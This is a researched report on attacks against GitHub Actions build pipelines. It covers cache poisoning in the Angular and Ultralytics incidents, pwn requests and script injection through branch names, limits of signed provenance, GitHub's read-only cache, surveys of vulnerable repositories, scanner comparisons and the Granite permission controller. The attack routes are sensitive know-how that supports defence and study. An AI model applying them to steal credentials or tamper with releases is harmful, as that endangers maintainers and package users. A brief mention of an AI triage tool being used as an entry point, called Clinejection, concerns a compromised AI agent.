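Khan also told GitHub that the cache token kept working for six hours, even after its job had finished. GitHub replied that his findings "do not present a significant security risk", because an attacker would first have to compromise the token. GitHub treated the job as already compromised and overlooked what an attacker could do to other jobs with the token. It changed the six-hour lifetime in late 2024, and since then an attacker has had to poison the cache while the job is still running.

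### Angular again, from a job that only printed text

A second change made the attack easier. GitHub used to enforce the 10 GB limit about once a day, so an attacker who had filled the cache had to wait for the next clean-up and hope that no legitimate job saved its entry first. On 20 November 2025 GitHub began deleting the excess immediately, which let an attacker empty the cache and refill it in a single run.

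Three weeks later, on 10 December, Angular's developers added a workflow to the repository for their shared tools. It only printed details of each pull request, including the branch name. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes how Khan's scanner flagged the workflow as open to script injection. The job had a read-only token and no secrets.

Khan put a command in a branch name and opened a pull request. The command started Cacheract, a program he had written to automate cache poisoning. Cacheract emptied the cache and replaced the entries that a scheduled workflow used. That workflow, which ran Renovate to update Angular's dependencies, restored the poisoned files the next day, and Cacheract sent Khan the personal access token of Angular's bot account.

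The token gave Khan less access than he had hoped, because the bot could change labels but not code in Angular's main repository. Google reserves its highest rewards for supply-chain compromises, so he used Angular's public automation code to work out how an attacker might continue.

The bot regularly opened pull requests to update the hashes of pinned actions, using forks that its token could change. Angular normally cancelled a pull request's approvals if someone altered it, but made an exception for the bot. An attacker with the token could therefore wait for a maintainer to approve an update, then replace the new hash with that of a hostile commit. The commit could even sit in a fork of GitHub's own checkout action. According to Houwing, Chainguard researchers showed in 2023 that a workflow can refer to a fork's commit as if it belonged to the original project. Once a maintainer merged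 the update, Angular's next build would run the hostile action in a job that held the private key of an app with administrative access to the main repository.

Khan tested none of this second half, because it would have meant putting malicious code into Angular. The theft of the bot's token is certain, but the rest depends on a maintainer merging an approved update without looking at it again, which is plausible for a routine change from a trusted bot. Google, which knows its own automation better than an outsider could, accepted the argument. It disabled the workflow on 12 December, a day after Khan's report, and in January 2026 paid him $31,337 for reporting a supply-chain compromise of a flagship project.

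Angular's developers made the well-known mistake of pasting a branch name into a script. But they had also followed the usual advice on limiting the damage by giving the job no secrets and a read-only token. That would have been enough, except that the job could still write to the shared cache.

### Ultralytics: the same route in a criminal attack

In December 2024, between Khan's two tests, criminals used the technique against Ultralytics, a computer vision library with about 68 million downloads from PyPI. An attacker opened a pull request from a branch whose name contained a command. A formatting workflow that ran on `pull_request_target` pasted the name into a script. The script ran the command, which stole the job's credentials, including its cache token.

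The attacker then poisoned the cache of Python packages that the publishing workflow restored. That workflow was supposed to run only for the project's lead developer, but according to Woodruff, the attacker removed that check, probably using the stolen credentials of the project's bot account. Ultralytics' own pipeline then built a release containing a cryptocurrency miner and uploaded it to PyPI.

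| Version | Published (UTC) | How it reached PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | Ultralytics' pipeline, with a poisoned cache |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | The same |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | Direct upload with an old PyPI token |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December | The same |

Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that PyPI removed the first compromised version after about 12 hours and the second after one hour. Users had noticed that the published code differed from the code on GitHub, and that their processors were running at full load.

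Ultralytics had moved to trusted publishing but had never revoked its old PyPI token, and the formatting job could still reach it. The attacker therefore probably could have published directly from the start, and nobody has explained why they went through the cache first. Fixing the cache would not have protected Ultralytics. The attack is good evidence that a poisoned cache can alter a release. It is weaker evidence that criminals can start from a job without secrets, as the second Angular test did, because this attack started from a job that could reach the token.

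The script that stole the cache token was nearly identical to one Khan had published in May, and Woodruff called it "a pre-weaponized script for a publicly known weakness". The attack shows that the method Khan demonstrated also works for other people on other projects.

### What signed provenance could and could not do

Khan had warned in 2024 that provenance, a package's signed build record, would not expose a poisoned cache. To show this, he published two releases of a small program from the same commit. The source code said to print "Hello, World!", but one release printed something else. Both had valid signatures because the correct workflow had built them from the correct commit. The altered file came from the cache, which the signed record does not describe.

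Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff replied that nothing had been bypassed, because the workflow had produced valid records and PyPI had verified them. A user who checked the signatures on the first two versions would have found nothing wrong.

The records did help the investigators. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), they showed that the first two versions came from the project's own workflow, so the malicious code must have been in the repository or entered during the build. The last two versions had no such records, which suggested that someone had uploaded them with a token.

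After the attack, Ultralytics added a no-cache option to its publishing workflow, according to its *New Release*. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) lists cache poisoning and an unsafe `pull_request_target` workflow as parts of the May 2026 attack on TanStack. The poisoned cache explains how hostile code got into a publishing job even though nobody had changed the job's workflow.

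### Caches at other build services

Researchers had found similar weaknesses beyond GitHub. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Gu, Ying et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) examined the caches of seven build services. It found flaws in how the services shared caches and let one branch or project inherit another's, and identified four ways for an attacker to plant malicious code or steal data.

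They then built a tool to examine open-source repositories. Many popular ones were potentially vulnerable, and 78 had high-value secrets in their caches. Some of the services' official templates contributed to the problem by saving sensitive files by default.

The figure of 78 concerns secrets that leak out of a cache. An attacker can exploit such a leak just by reading the cache, whereas poisoning requires writing to it. If a job on a GitHub project's default branch caches a password file along with its dependencies, jobs on any branch can restore the file, and so can an ordinary run for an outsider's pull request. The number of projects whose caches an attacker could poison may be much larger or smaller.

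### GitHub's read-only cache

GitHub changed the default on 26 June 2026, six weeks after the TanStack attack and more than two years after Khan's first test. A job now gets a read-only cache token if it runs in the context of the default branch and someone who isn't a collaborator could have triggered it. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes the old behaviour as a path to stealing production secrets, a very different assessment from the one GitHub had given Khan.

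| What started the job | Could it write to the default branch's cache before? | Can it now? |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | No | No |
| `pull_request_target` or `issue_comment` | Yes | No, unless the workflow opts out |
| `workflow_run` after a fork's pull request | Yes | No, unless the workflow opts out |
| A push to the default branch, a schedule or a manual start there | Yes | Yes |

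The restricted jobs can still restore files from the cache, so they lose little speed. If one tries to save an entry, it logs a warning and continues. For projects that relied on these jobs to fill the cache, GitHub advises using a workflow that runs on a push instead.

The read-only cache is a more thorough fix than the new checkout action GitHub had released eight days earlier. The checkout action would not have stopped Khan in December 2025, because his command was in a branch name, but the read-only cache would have stopped him however his code had got in. It would also have blocked the route Khan found in *Clinejection*, which led from an AI tool that sorted bug reports to the publishing tokens of Cline, a coding assistant.

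A workflow or a single job can opt out by declaring a `cache-mode` that allows writing. GitHub warns that doing this in a `pull_request_target` workflow brings back the risk of poisoning. Reviewers can at least see the opt-out in the workflow file, as they can with the one for unsafe checkouts.

### The routes that remain

Jobs that run on a push can still write to the default branch's cache, and they also run other people's code. Suppose the maintainers in the example have moved their tests of outsiders' code to `pull_request`, but test each change again after merging it, in a job with a read-only token and no secrets. If an attacker takes over one of the library's dependencies, the malicious version can poison the cache from that job, and the release job will restore the poisoned cache as before. Khan warned of this risk from dependencies in 2024.

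The simplest protection is for the release job not to restore a cache, which both Khan and PyPI recommend. This makes releases a little slower but works however the attacker got into the earlier job. Maintainers may have to check for caching they didn't enable, because some actions that install a programming language, such as GitHub's setup-go, turn it on by default. The advice should also apply to other jobs that have secrets, since Khan got the Angular bot's token from a job that only updated dependencies.

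Some companies share cached build results through their own storage, where GitHub's new rule has no effect. In 2025, Nx, whose build tool relies on such caches, described a flaw that lets a build of an unreviewed pull request store a result that a trusted build later reuses. Nx sells a competing cache, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the mechanism is the same as on GitHub.

An attacker can also use build artifacts to get from one job to another, because GitHub's separation of caches by branch does not apply to them. A `workflow_run` job that runs a program from a fork's artifact is open to a pwn request regardless of cache restrictions.

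Artifacts can also leak credentials directly. GitHub stores them for up to 90 days, and anyone can download those of a public project. Palo Alto Networks researchers scanned the artifacts of popular projects and found working tokens, most often for GitHub (*ArtiPACKED*, 2024). Houwing adds that some of the projects belonged to Google, Microsoft and AWS.

Woodruff's talk explains one way this happens. The checkout action saves the GITHUB_TOKEN in a hidden file in the project's directory, and a later step uploads the whole directory as an artifact. A thief has to download the artifact and use the token before the job ends, but a cloud credential in the same artifact may work for much longer. GitHub has since changed its upload action to skip hidden files by default, but the action still uploads a password that a job has written to an ordinary file.

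## Measurements of public repositories: how common the mistakes are and why they persist

Incidents and demonstrations have shown that one bad workflow can leak a project's publishing credentials. Since 2022, researchers have tried to count how many projects have such a workflow. Their results range from 99.8% of all workflows to eight repositories in 30,000, mainly because some counted every departure from GitHub's security advice and others counted only the flaws that would let an attacker in.

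### The first counts

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. They reported that 99.8% of the workflows had more access than they needed, and that 23.7% ran on pull requests and used code from the repository, so a stranger could run commands in them.

GitHub withholds secrets and write access from the ordinary run for a fork's pull request, so a stranger would find little to steal there. Test workflows are also meant to run contributors' code. The two figures together therefore don't show that strangers could do harm by rewriting the code behind almost a quarter of workflows.

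The 99.8% figure reflects GitHub's default more than developers' decisions, because the old read-and-write default was still in force and hardly any developer had asked for less. Researchers still quote the outdated figure in the present tense, for example in *Beyond the YAML File* (Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman, 2026). The 23.7% figure is uncertain. It would be about 106,000 workflows, but elsewhere in the paper Koishybayev and colleagues report that a pull request could run arbitrary code in 146,803 workflows, or 33%.

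*Continuous Intrusion* (Gu et al., 2023) examined how several build services handle tokens. According to *Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei et al., 2026), the 2023 study identified four new kinds of attack and found leaked tokens and excessive privileges in repositories belonging to GitHub, Google and Microsoft. Companies with large security teams evidently make these mistakes too.

*Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo, 2022) reported 24,905 security issues across 646 repositories. The repositories belonged to 50 projects picked at random from the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub, or were dependencies of those projects. The researchers' tool, GHAST, compares each workflow with GitHub's guidelines. It classed 24,885 of the issues as misconfigurations, such as actions not pinned to a hash, and only 20 as vulnerabilities that an attacker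 could exploit directly. The researchers confirmed all 20 by testing them on their own runner.

Strangers could not reach all of those 20 either. Nine were workflows open to script injection, and only two of those could run without help from the repository's owners. Ten were jobs that handled a secret carelessly, for example in a way that might print it to the log. The paper's breakdown does not account for the last one.

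*Argus* (Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2023) searched a much larger sample, 2,778,483 workflows from 1,014,819 repositories, for script injection alone. Its tool traces text controlled by strangers through each step of a workflow to see whether it reaches a command. In one case, the design tool Dynamo's workflow took the text of a bug report, used another project's action to replace the double quotation marks with hyphens, and pasted the result into a shell command. The replacement stopped an attacker from closing the quotation early, but the shell would still run a command written as `$(...)`, as it did in the Nx attack. A scanner that checked only the last step would find the output of an action, with no sign that a stranger had written the text.

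Argus flagged 27,465 workflows, about 1% of the total. The researchers checked 5,643 of these by hand and confirmed script injection in 5,298, or 94%. They judged that an attacker could use 4,307 of those 5,298 to compromise the repository. In the other 991, an attacker's commands would have run without access to secrets or a token with write permission.

Some of the 4,307 workflows were vulnerable because of unexpected behaviour by GitHub. Opening a pull request between two branches of the same repository was supposed to require write access, but Muralee and colleagues found that anyone could do it if the branches already existed. An outsider could not change any code this way, but could write the pull request's title and description. GitHub gave the job access to secrets because both branches belonged to the project. A change at GitHub could make such a workflow safe or unsafe without anyone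 editing the file.

A low severity rating can also understate the risk. Khan reached a bot's access token from an Angular workflow through the shared cache, and that workflow would have ranked among the least serious cases.

### Two scans of 30,000 repositories

In June 2026, two security companies each published a scan of about 30,000 popular repositories. Novee, which sells AI-based penetration testing, flagged 654 repositories and said it had confirmed that more than 300 were fully exploitable. It called the pattern Cordyceps. *Novee Uncovers Cordyceps the Latest Threat to CI CD Pipelines* (2026) describes the sample as "high-impact" repositories and quotes Novee researcher Elad Meged, who wrote that an attacker needed only a free account.

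In the typical route, according to SecurityWeek, an untrusted pull request or comment starts a workflow with few privileges, and its output then reaches a second workflow that can sign in to cloud services. A scanner that examines each file separately could easily miss this, because the first workflow has nothing to steal and the second never fetches untrusted code. The affected organisations included Microsoft, Google and Apache, according to UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took to hijack Microsoft*.

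Novee classed 300 of 30,000 repositories, or 1%, as "fully exploitable". Its definition of that term covers code execution, credential theft and supply-chain compromise. If code execution alone was enough to qualify, some of the 300 may have had little worth stealing.

Kaspersky (2026) examined more than 130,000 workflows in GitHub's most-starred repositories and reported over 250,000 potential misconfigurations. Only 10% of the repositories triggered no alert. The company rated 59.8% of the findings as low risk, 39.8% as medium and 0.4% as high. It classed 200 repositories as high-risk and found that eight of them had critical flaws that could lead to a supply-chain compromise.

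Kaspersky's *Potential Threat* says that the 250,000 deviations are not vulnerabilities in themselves. The most common were overly broad or default permissions, dependencies without a fixed version, and settings applied to a whole workflow instead of one job. Careless handling of text from outsiders, which let attackers into Nx, was much rarer.

Novee's count of exploitable repositories is more than 37 times Kaspersky's count of critical ones. The samples may account for some of the difference, since "high-impact" and "most-starred" repositories are not necessarily the same, but the method probably matters more. Novee looked for routes through several workflows, while Kaspersky applied a general set of rules from a product it sells. Kaspersky's eight are the critical cases its team found, and it does not claim that all the other repositories were safe. Because scanners look for different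 things, Fares and colleagues compared nine of them for scope and consistency.

### How hundreds of issues can mean one way in

The GHAST total averages 498 issues per project, or 39 per repository, since the study covered about 13 repositories for each project. An ordinary repository can come close to that. Suppose it has four workflows, each of which uses four slightly outdated third-party actions by tag and doesn't declare its permissions. A scanner like GHAST would report 16 unpinned actions, 16 outdated ones and four missing permission settings, for a total of 36 issues. If all four workflows run only when a maintainer pushes code, a stranger cannot start any of them.

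Suppose there are 100 such repositories, and one of them also builds strangers' pull requests in a job that holds its npm publishing token. The scanner reports about 3,600 minor issues, and 1% of the repositories are exploitable. If that repository's owner pinned every action and declared every permission, its minor issues would disappear, but any stranger could still steal the npm token.

The studies' own figures have the same shape.

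| Scan | Repositories | What it flagged | Serious cases reported | Serious cases per 100 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHAST, 2022 | 646 | 24,905 issues | 20 flaws | 3.1 |
| Argus, 2023 | 1,014,819 | 27,465 workflows | 4,307 workflows | 0.4 |
| Novee, 2026 | About 30,000 | 654 repositories | More than 300 repositories | 1.0 |
| Kaspersky, 2026 | About 30,000 | More than 250,000 issues | 8 repositories | 0.03 |

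The first rate drops to 0.3 if it includes only the two injection flaws that anyone could trigger. The Argus rate is probably too low, because the researchers checked only about a fifth of the flagged workflows and Argus did not look for pwn requests. But Argus flagged just 1.6% of the repositories, so checking the remaining flagged workflows could not have raised the rate much. A reasonable estimate is that about one in 100 popular public repositories, or somewhat fewer, had a flaw that a stranger could exploit directly.

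Even a rate of one percent would mean almost 3,400 of the 338,812 repositories that Kubo and colleagues studied. The attackers behind hackerbot-claw and prt-scan searched for vulnerable projects automatically, so a project could not rely on being hard to find.

The minor issues also matter, but for different attacks. The day before the attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a scanner would have listed each workflow that used the action by tag as a routine misconfiguration. Counts of unpinned actions therefore help estimate how far a similar attack could spread, but not how many repositories an outsider can break into today.

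### QGIS and the credentials behind a flaw

A percentage also gives every exploitable repository the same weight. The security company JFrog built an AI agent to search for dangerous workflows, and *pull_request_target Exploitation* (Haryati, 2026) describes four of the projects where the agent found them. Haryati does not give the number of repositories searched, so these cases cannot be turned into a rate, but they show how much the exposed credentials varied.

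| Project | What ran the contributor's code | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|
| QGIS, a mapping program | Pre-commit checks | GITHUB_TOKEN that could change the code |
| SDKMAN, an installer for Java tools | A build script in the repository | GITHUB_TOKEN that could change the code |
| Typst, a typesetting system | Tests written in Rust | Cloud credentials for changing packages, and the private key of a GitHub app |
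| Theia, a programming environment | npm's installation and build commands | GITHUB_TOKEN, a deployment token and a token for publishing packages |

All four used `pull_request_target` and ran the proposed code, so each was an ordinary pwn request. The mistake is easiest to overlook in the QGIS case, where the workflow ran pre-commit, a tool that checks files for formatting errors and similar problems. Pre-commit takes its list of checks from the project's own files, and the contributor could change those files to include any command. A maintainer might miss this by assuming that the tool only reads the contribution.

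Haryati lists modifying workflows as a later step in the QGIS attack. A GITHUB_TOKEN does not allow that directly, but an attacker could have altered a script that a workflow calls, as Khan and Stawinski did at PyTorch.

At Typst, JFrog's researchers took tokens and confirmed write access to the repository. The app's private key was more dangerous than a GITHUB_TOKEN, because its holder could keep creating tokens for repositories across the Typst organisation until someone revoked the key. The project also distributes Typst's packages, so an attacker could have reached its users without compromising a second registry. A study like Novee's would count Typst as one repository, the same as a hobby project whose token expires in two minutes.

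### Fixes that never reached older branches

Some owners fix a flaw only on the default branch. Many projects also keep release branches, from which they or their users build older versions. Ma and colleagues measured how often fixes reached those branches. They ran zizmor, a workflow scanner, on workflow files before and after each of 1,903,191 changes. They counted a change as a security fix if it removed at least one finding and added none, which gave them 69,865 fixes in 24,238 projects.

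They then checked 474,490 release branches as they stood in June 2026. The flaw that the owners had fixed on the default branch was still present on 47.3% of them, and 36.1% did not contain the workflow. Among the branches that did, 74.0% were still vulnerable by zizmor's standard. To check the scanner, two of the researchers reviewed its findings on 200 randomly chosen files and looked for flaws it had missed. They found that 96.8% of its findings were correct and that it had detected 99.1% of the flaws. These figures measure how well zizmor applies its rules, not how many of the flaws an attacker could use.

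Large projects strongly influence the 47.3% figure. One fix in DataLens, a data analysis program, was missing from 2,971 branches, so that project alone counts thousands of times. The share of projects with at least one unfixed release branch, 29.6%, is a better guide to how many owners have the problem. Active branches are affected too. In a random sample of 600, 46.5% of the branches updated in the previous six months were unfixed.

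Owners left some kinds of flaw behind much more often than others.

| Flaw fixed on the default branch | Release branches still affected, among those where the fix was relevant |
|---|---|
| Checkout leaves the GITHUB_TOKEN on disk | 93.6% |
| Actions not pinned | 91.6% |
| GITHUB_TOKEN has too many permissions | 81.7% |
| Possible script injection | 66.4% |
| Dangerous trigger | 33.0% |

Dangerous triggers, the mistake most likely to give a stranger access, were the least likely of these mistakes to remain. Old copies of `pull_request_target` workflows have also been much less dangerous since GitHub changed its rules in December 2025. Unpinned actions on a release branch are now a more realistic danger, because a maintainer who builds a security update for an old version may run an altered action in the same job as the publishing credentials.

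Fixes often took months to reach other branches when someone carried them over separately. Ma and colleagues examined the history of 78,907 repaired branches. More than half had received the fix on the same day as the default branch, most likely through an automatic merge. In 19,476 branches, someone seemed to have carried the fix over separately, with a median delay of 243 days.

A fix often can't be copied directly from one branch to another. On 60.5% of the unrepaired branches, the part of the workflow that the owners had changed no longer existed in the same place, perhaps because someone had renamed a job. Applying the original edit unchanged worked for only 18.0% of a sample of 12,000 files. The researchers' tool, which uses a language model for the difficult cases, produced an acceptable repair for 67.9%. They judged repairs mainly with automatic checks and ran only 17 of the repaired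 workflows, all successfully.

They also filed a report with a finished patch in the issue trackers of 176 projects. Owners confirmed 44 of the reports and had resolved 16 when the study appeared, usually by deleting the branch, but merged only two of the patches. Owners declined 62 reports. Of these, 34 concerned branches they did not plan to maintain, and in 22 cases they said that the weakness did not apply to them. The scanner could correctly identify a pattern that posed no risk in that project.

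### How many projects use the recommended safeguards

Kubo and colleagues counted projects that followed GitHub's advice. In June 2025 they downloaded 338,812 public repositories with workflows and at least ten stars, and tested each for five safeguards. They then surveyed developers about the same safeguards. For each safeguard, the table gives its rate of use among repositories where it was relevant, and the share of surveyed non-users who had not heard of it.

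| Safeguard | Repositories using it | Non-users unaware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping event text, such as pull request titles, out of scripts | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Pinning third-party actions | 16.2% | 21.3% |
| Using Dependabot to update actions | 10.7% | 36.2% |
| CODEOWNERS, a file that assigns reviewers to parts of the code | 7.1% | 41.4% |
| Scorecard, a tool that rates a repository's security | 0.6% | 71.6% |

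The researchers checked their program's results by hand for 100 repositories containing 250 workflows and found no errors. This confirms the program followed their definitions, but two of those definitions affect how to read the results.

The 47.1% in the first row is the share of relevant repositories that failed the test, not the share that were vulnerable. A repository failed if any script used information from the triggering event, even something harmless like a pull request's number, and the researchers did not check whether the job had secrets. The 20,511 repositories that failed are 6% of the whole sample, and the number open to an attack like the one on Nx must be much smaller.

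The pinning figure probably overstates how many projects are protected. It includes projects that refer to an action by tag if GitHub has verified the action's creator, but an attacker who takes over the creator's account can still move the tag. The 21.3% beside it is for pinning to a hash, the stricter method. In 2022, Koishybayev and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of repositories followed GitHub's advice on hashes.

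Projects with many stars were hardly more likely to use these safeguards than projects with few, so users cannot infer from a project's popularity that its workflows are well protected. Recently active projects were more likely to use them, especially Dependabot and Scorecard. Projects with more workflows were less likely to have pinned everything or kept event text out of every script, partly because one bad line anywhere was enough to fail the test.

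Another 20,170 repositories already had a Dependabot configuration file, but it did not list actions. Their owners had presumably set up Dependabot for their software's libraries, and either did not realise that the workflow had dependencies too or did not want more update requests.

### What developers knew

In July 2025, Kubo and colleagues sent their survey to 1,800 people who had configured GitHub Actions and listed an email address on their profile, and 102 completed it. The respondents had been developing software for 12.3 years on average, and 88.2% owned or administered the repository they described, so most were in a position to make changes. They were probably more interested in the subject than most, since 43.4% said they used Dependabot for their actions, four times the rate in the public repositories.

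For every safeguard except pinning to a hash, even this group's most common reason for not using it was that they didn't know about it. But 95% of the respondents said they consulted GitHub's official documentation when they set up workflows. They probably read the pages on how to make a workflow run and never reached the separate page on security, which developers in preliminary interviews had described as long and difficult.

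GitHub also blames a lack of awareness, specifically of how the parts of a workflow interact. This explanation fits the attacks better, because a maintainer may know what a trigger, a checkout and a test command each do and still not see that combining them gives a stranger the project's credentials.

Many developers knew about pinning and had decided against it. Of the 75 who did not pin to hashes, 23 considered it unnecessary or too strict, 19 mentioned the maintenance work, and only 16 had not heard of it. One respondent worried that pinning would make the project more vulnerable by delaying security fixes. Kubo and colleagues reply that Dependabot, which the respondent had not known about, solves this by proposing updates. But the worry was reasonable, since pinning did delay GitHub's safer checkout action for some projects in 2026.

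Other respondents misunderstood a safeguard or had no use for it. Several thought they could not use Dependabot because it did not support their programming language, but it updates actions regardless of the project's language. One sole maintainer reasonably saw no point in a file that assigns reviewers.

After reading a short explanation, an average of 46.8% of respondents who had not known about a safeguard said they would adopt it. Saying so in a survey is easy, and the response to Ma and colleagues' patches was less encouraging. But those patches were for old branches, where owners have less reason to act, so the true effect of telling people is probably somewhere between the two. Effort seems to be a large part of the problem, since 79.4% of respondents chose low maintenance as one of the factors that mattered most to them, more than twice as many as chose clear effectiveness against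 a risk.

The survey also helps explain why thefts go unnoticed. About four in five respondents said they did not review GitHub's logs of workflow-related events. Of these, 45% saw no need and 43.8% did not know the logs existed. Most respondents wanted GitHub's help but wanted to make the final decision themselves, and only one favoured full automation. GitHub's changes to its defaults since December 2025 go against that preference, but they protect maintainers who have never heard of the problem.

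### What the counts leave out

All these studies rely on what outsiders can see, so they leave out private repositories. Pwn requests are probably rarer there, but nobody can estimate from public files how many companies are exposed to a campaign like Gheist, which used stolen tokens to run workflows in private repositories.

Important settings are also invisible in public repositories. Kubo and colleagues excluded six of the 16 security practices GitHub recommends because they could not determine from public data whether a project followed them. Benedetti and colleagues found that 62% of workflows declared no permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN, so those workflows used the repository's default, which the public cannot see. A scanner that reads only the workflow file may therefore report the same problem in a new repository with a read-only token and in an older one whose token can change the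 code. Rules that restrict an environment's secrets to the main branch are also set outside the workflow file, so a careful project may look less secure than it is.

A repository can also contain workflow files that no longer run. Khatami and colleagues revisited 946 repositories at the end of 2024 and found recorded runs in only 765, although the original collection had included only repositories with run histories. Some projects had disabled a workflow or stopped using it but left the file in place. A flaw in a disabled workflow is not an immediate danger, but it could become one if someone re-enabled the workflow.

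The samples favour popular projects. Attackers are less selective, and most of prt-scan's victims were hobby projects that would not have been among Kaspersky's or Novee's 30,000. If stars make little difference to how carefully people configure workflows, small projects may have flaws about as often as large ones. Nobody has measured this for exploitable flaws.

Public files may show that a job uses a secret called `NPM_TOKEN`, but not whether the token still works, which packages it can publish or whether anyone has stolen it.

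The counts are also becoming outdated, since all of the scans predate GitHub's planned block on `pull_request_target` in December 2026. If the block is in effect, strangers can no longer trigger many of these workflows, though they can still trigger the comment-triggered ones that Novee also found.

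## Tests of scanners and runtime restrictions

Most counts of risky workflows come from scanners, which maintainers can also run on their own repositories. Fares and colleagues ran nine scanners on the same files and found that they disagreed widely. Other defences restrict a job while it runs. Researchers have tested one of these, Granite, against working attacks, but the case for firewalls and for GitHub's planned changes to secrets is still based on argument rather than on such tests.

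### Nine scanners on the same workflows

Fares and colleagues began with 30 candidates and kept nine open-source scanners that had recent updates and could run on an ordinary computer. They excluded CodeQL, GitHub's own scanner, because one of its components is not open source. They collected the workflows in February 2026 from popular repositories of nine large technology companies. The scanner versions were at least eight months older, so the results don't cover rules added since.

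The researchers sorted the scanners' 83 rules into ten kinds of weakness: script injection, dangerous triggers, excessive permissions, unpinned dependencies, exposed secrets, unverified artifacts, components with known flaws, conditions that are always true, instructions the runner may not be able to interpret, and a lack of other security checks. Because these categories come from the scanners' own rules, the comparison cannot reveal a kind of weakness that all nine scanners miss.

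| Scanner | Main subject | Kinds of weakness covered | Reports of script injection | Reports of unpinned dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | Workflow security in general | 10 | 1,778 | 2,003 |
| poutine | Third-party components | 7 | 107 | Not covered |
| actionlint | Errors in workflow files | 5 | 31 | Not covered |
| Scorecard | The whole repository | 5 | 5 | 11,347 |
| semgrep | Injection and dangerous triggers | 2 | 255 | Not covered |
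| scharf | Pinning | 1 | Not covered | 10,202 |
| pinny | Pinning | 1 | Not covered | 9,811 |
| frizbee | Pinning | 1 | Not covered | 8,020 |
| ggshield | Secrets written into files | 1 | Not covered | Not covered |

The third column is a poor guide to what a scanner will find. zizmor has rules for all ten kinds but reported nothing for three of them. One of the three was components with known flaws, and poutine found 121 of those in the same files.

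The scanners also define the same weakness differently. zizmor reports any expression that GitHub would insert into a script. It would have flagged the line that let the attacker into Nx, but it also flags many expressions that outsiders can't control. Among the pinning tools, frizbee deliberately ignores actions that follow a project's main branch, while scharf counts even commented-out lines. Scorecard's total is even higher because it includes the tools that install packages.

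zizmor and poutine reported similar numbers of dangerous triggers, 196 and 201, but zizmor reports the trigger wherever it appears, while poutine reports it only in combination with something risky. Scorecard and semgrep use a narrower definition, close to a textbook pwn request, and found 16 and 15 cases. semgrep missed one because the workflow's author wrote the commit to fetch as a conditional expression. Scorecard's 16 cases were in 11 workflows, or 0.4% of the total, and some of those jobs may never have run the code they fetched.

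### How often the scanners were right

To check accuracy, two of the researchers separately labelled 54 of the workflows by hand. They confirmed 448 weaknesses, of which 330 were unpinned dependencies. Only 52 were excessive permissions, script injection or dangerous triggers, the kinds most directly involved in the thefts described so far.

zizmor found about 37 of those 52, Scorecard about 31 and poutine about two. Around 40% of zizmor's reports on these weaknesses were correct, compared with 61% of Scorecard's. Across all seven kinds that both zizmor and poutine cover, a maintainer using zizmor would have to read about four reports for each real weakness. With poutine it would be fewer than two, but poutine missed 89% of the weaknesses.

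Fares and colleagues nevertheless recommend poutine and actionlint as the basic combination for every project. In their own tests, actionlint found every case of instructions the runner may not understand, but it missed all 52 excessive permissions and script injections, so the two tools together would have found about two of them. A project worried about stolen credentials would probably do better to start with zizmor or Scorecard and accept the false alarms. Both typically take a quarter of a second or less per workflow, compared with about 28 seconds for semgrep.

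The sample is too small to rank the scanners on the most dangerous mistakes. Of its 52 cases, 35 are excessive permissions. Three are dangerous triggers, and the other 14 are script injections from five workflows, so one unusual file could change the ranking.

zizmor's results also look much worse here than in the study of release branches by Ma and colleagues, where almost all of its findings were correct. That study checked only whether zizmor had applied its own rules properly, while Fares and colleagues decided for themselves what counted as a weakness and then compared the scanner's reports with their list.

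None of the nine scanners looks far beyond the actions named in a workflow file. They mostly skip any other actions that those actions use, so a scan would probably not have shown the maintainers of tj-actions/changed-files that they depended on reviewdog. A scan also can't show that someone has moved a tag to malicious code, because the workflow file doesn't change.

### Granite: a separate permission for each step

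Normally, all the steps in a job share one GITHUB_TOKEN. Granite, built by Moazen and colleagues, keeps the token away from all of them. It consists of a modified version of GitHub's self-hosted runner program and a controller that runs in a separate container.

When a job arrives, the runner passes the token to the controller. Each step receives a random identifier instead, which existing actions use as they would the token. The runner sends the step's requests to GitHub through the controller. The controller uses the address and type of each request to work out which permission the request needs, then checks whether the step may use that permission. If so, it replaces the identifier with the real token and forwards the request. The identifier stops working when the step ends.

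In the activeadmin job described earlier, an altered version of the step that lists changed files could still try to approve a pull request. The controller would recognise the step and block the request, because the step's policy allows it only to read pull requests. If the altered code contacted GitHub directly, it would have only the identifier, which GitHub does not accept.

Granite can propose a policy for what each step may do by running the workflow in an observation mode, which records the permissions each step uses without refusing any. It keeps separate records for each trigger, because the same action may need to read pull requests when a pull request starts the job but need no permissions after a push. The developer has to use trusted versions of the actions during observation, since any permissions a malicious version used would be included in the proposed policy.

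Observation can also miss a permission. One popular action, for example, opens a pull request only if the job has changed files. If no files changed during the observed runs, Granite would block the action the first time it tried to open a pull request, which is safe but still breaks the job.

### What the Granite experiments measured

Moazen and colleagues estimated that in 46.3% of 12,915 jobs from popular repositories, at least one step had a permission that only another step needed. Much of that excess is harmless. They later ran 39 jobs under Granite and found excess permissions in 38, but in only 14 after they ignored permission to read what anyone can read in a public repository. If the same proportion (14 of 38) held in the larger set, about 17% of jobs would have an excess worth removing. This figure is rough because the researchers chose the 39 jobs to cover many different actions.

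The 39 jobs came from a group of 48 that the researchers tested on both the ordinary runner and Granite. Eight failed on both. One failed only on Granite, because it needed access to the machine's Docker service, which a hostile step could use to escape its container. This is a good result for compatibility, but Granite was in observation mode. Rerouting the requests broke almost nothing, but the test didn't check whether jobs keep working when Granite enforces a policy. The researchers had also excluded jobs that needed credentials for outside services, which would rule out many release jobs.

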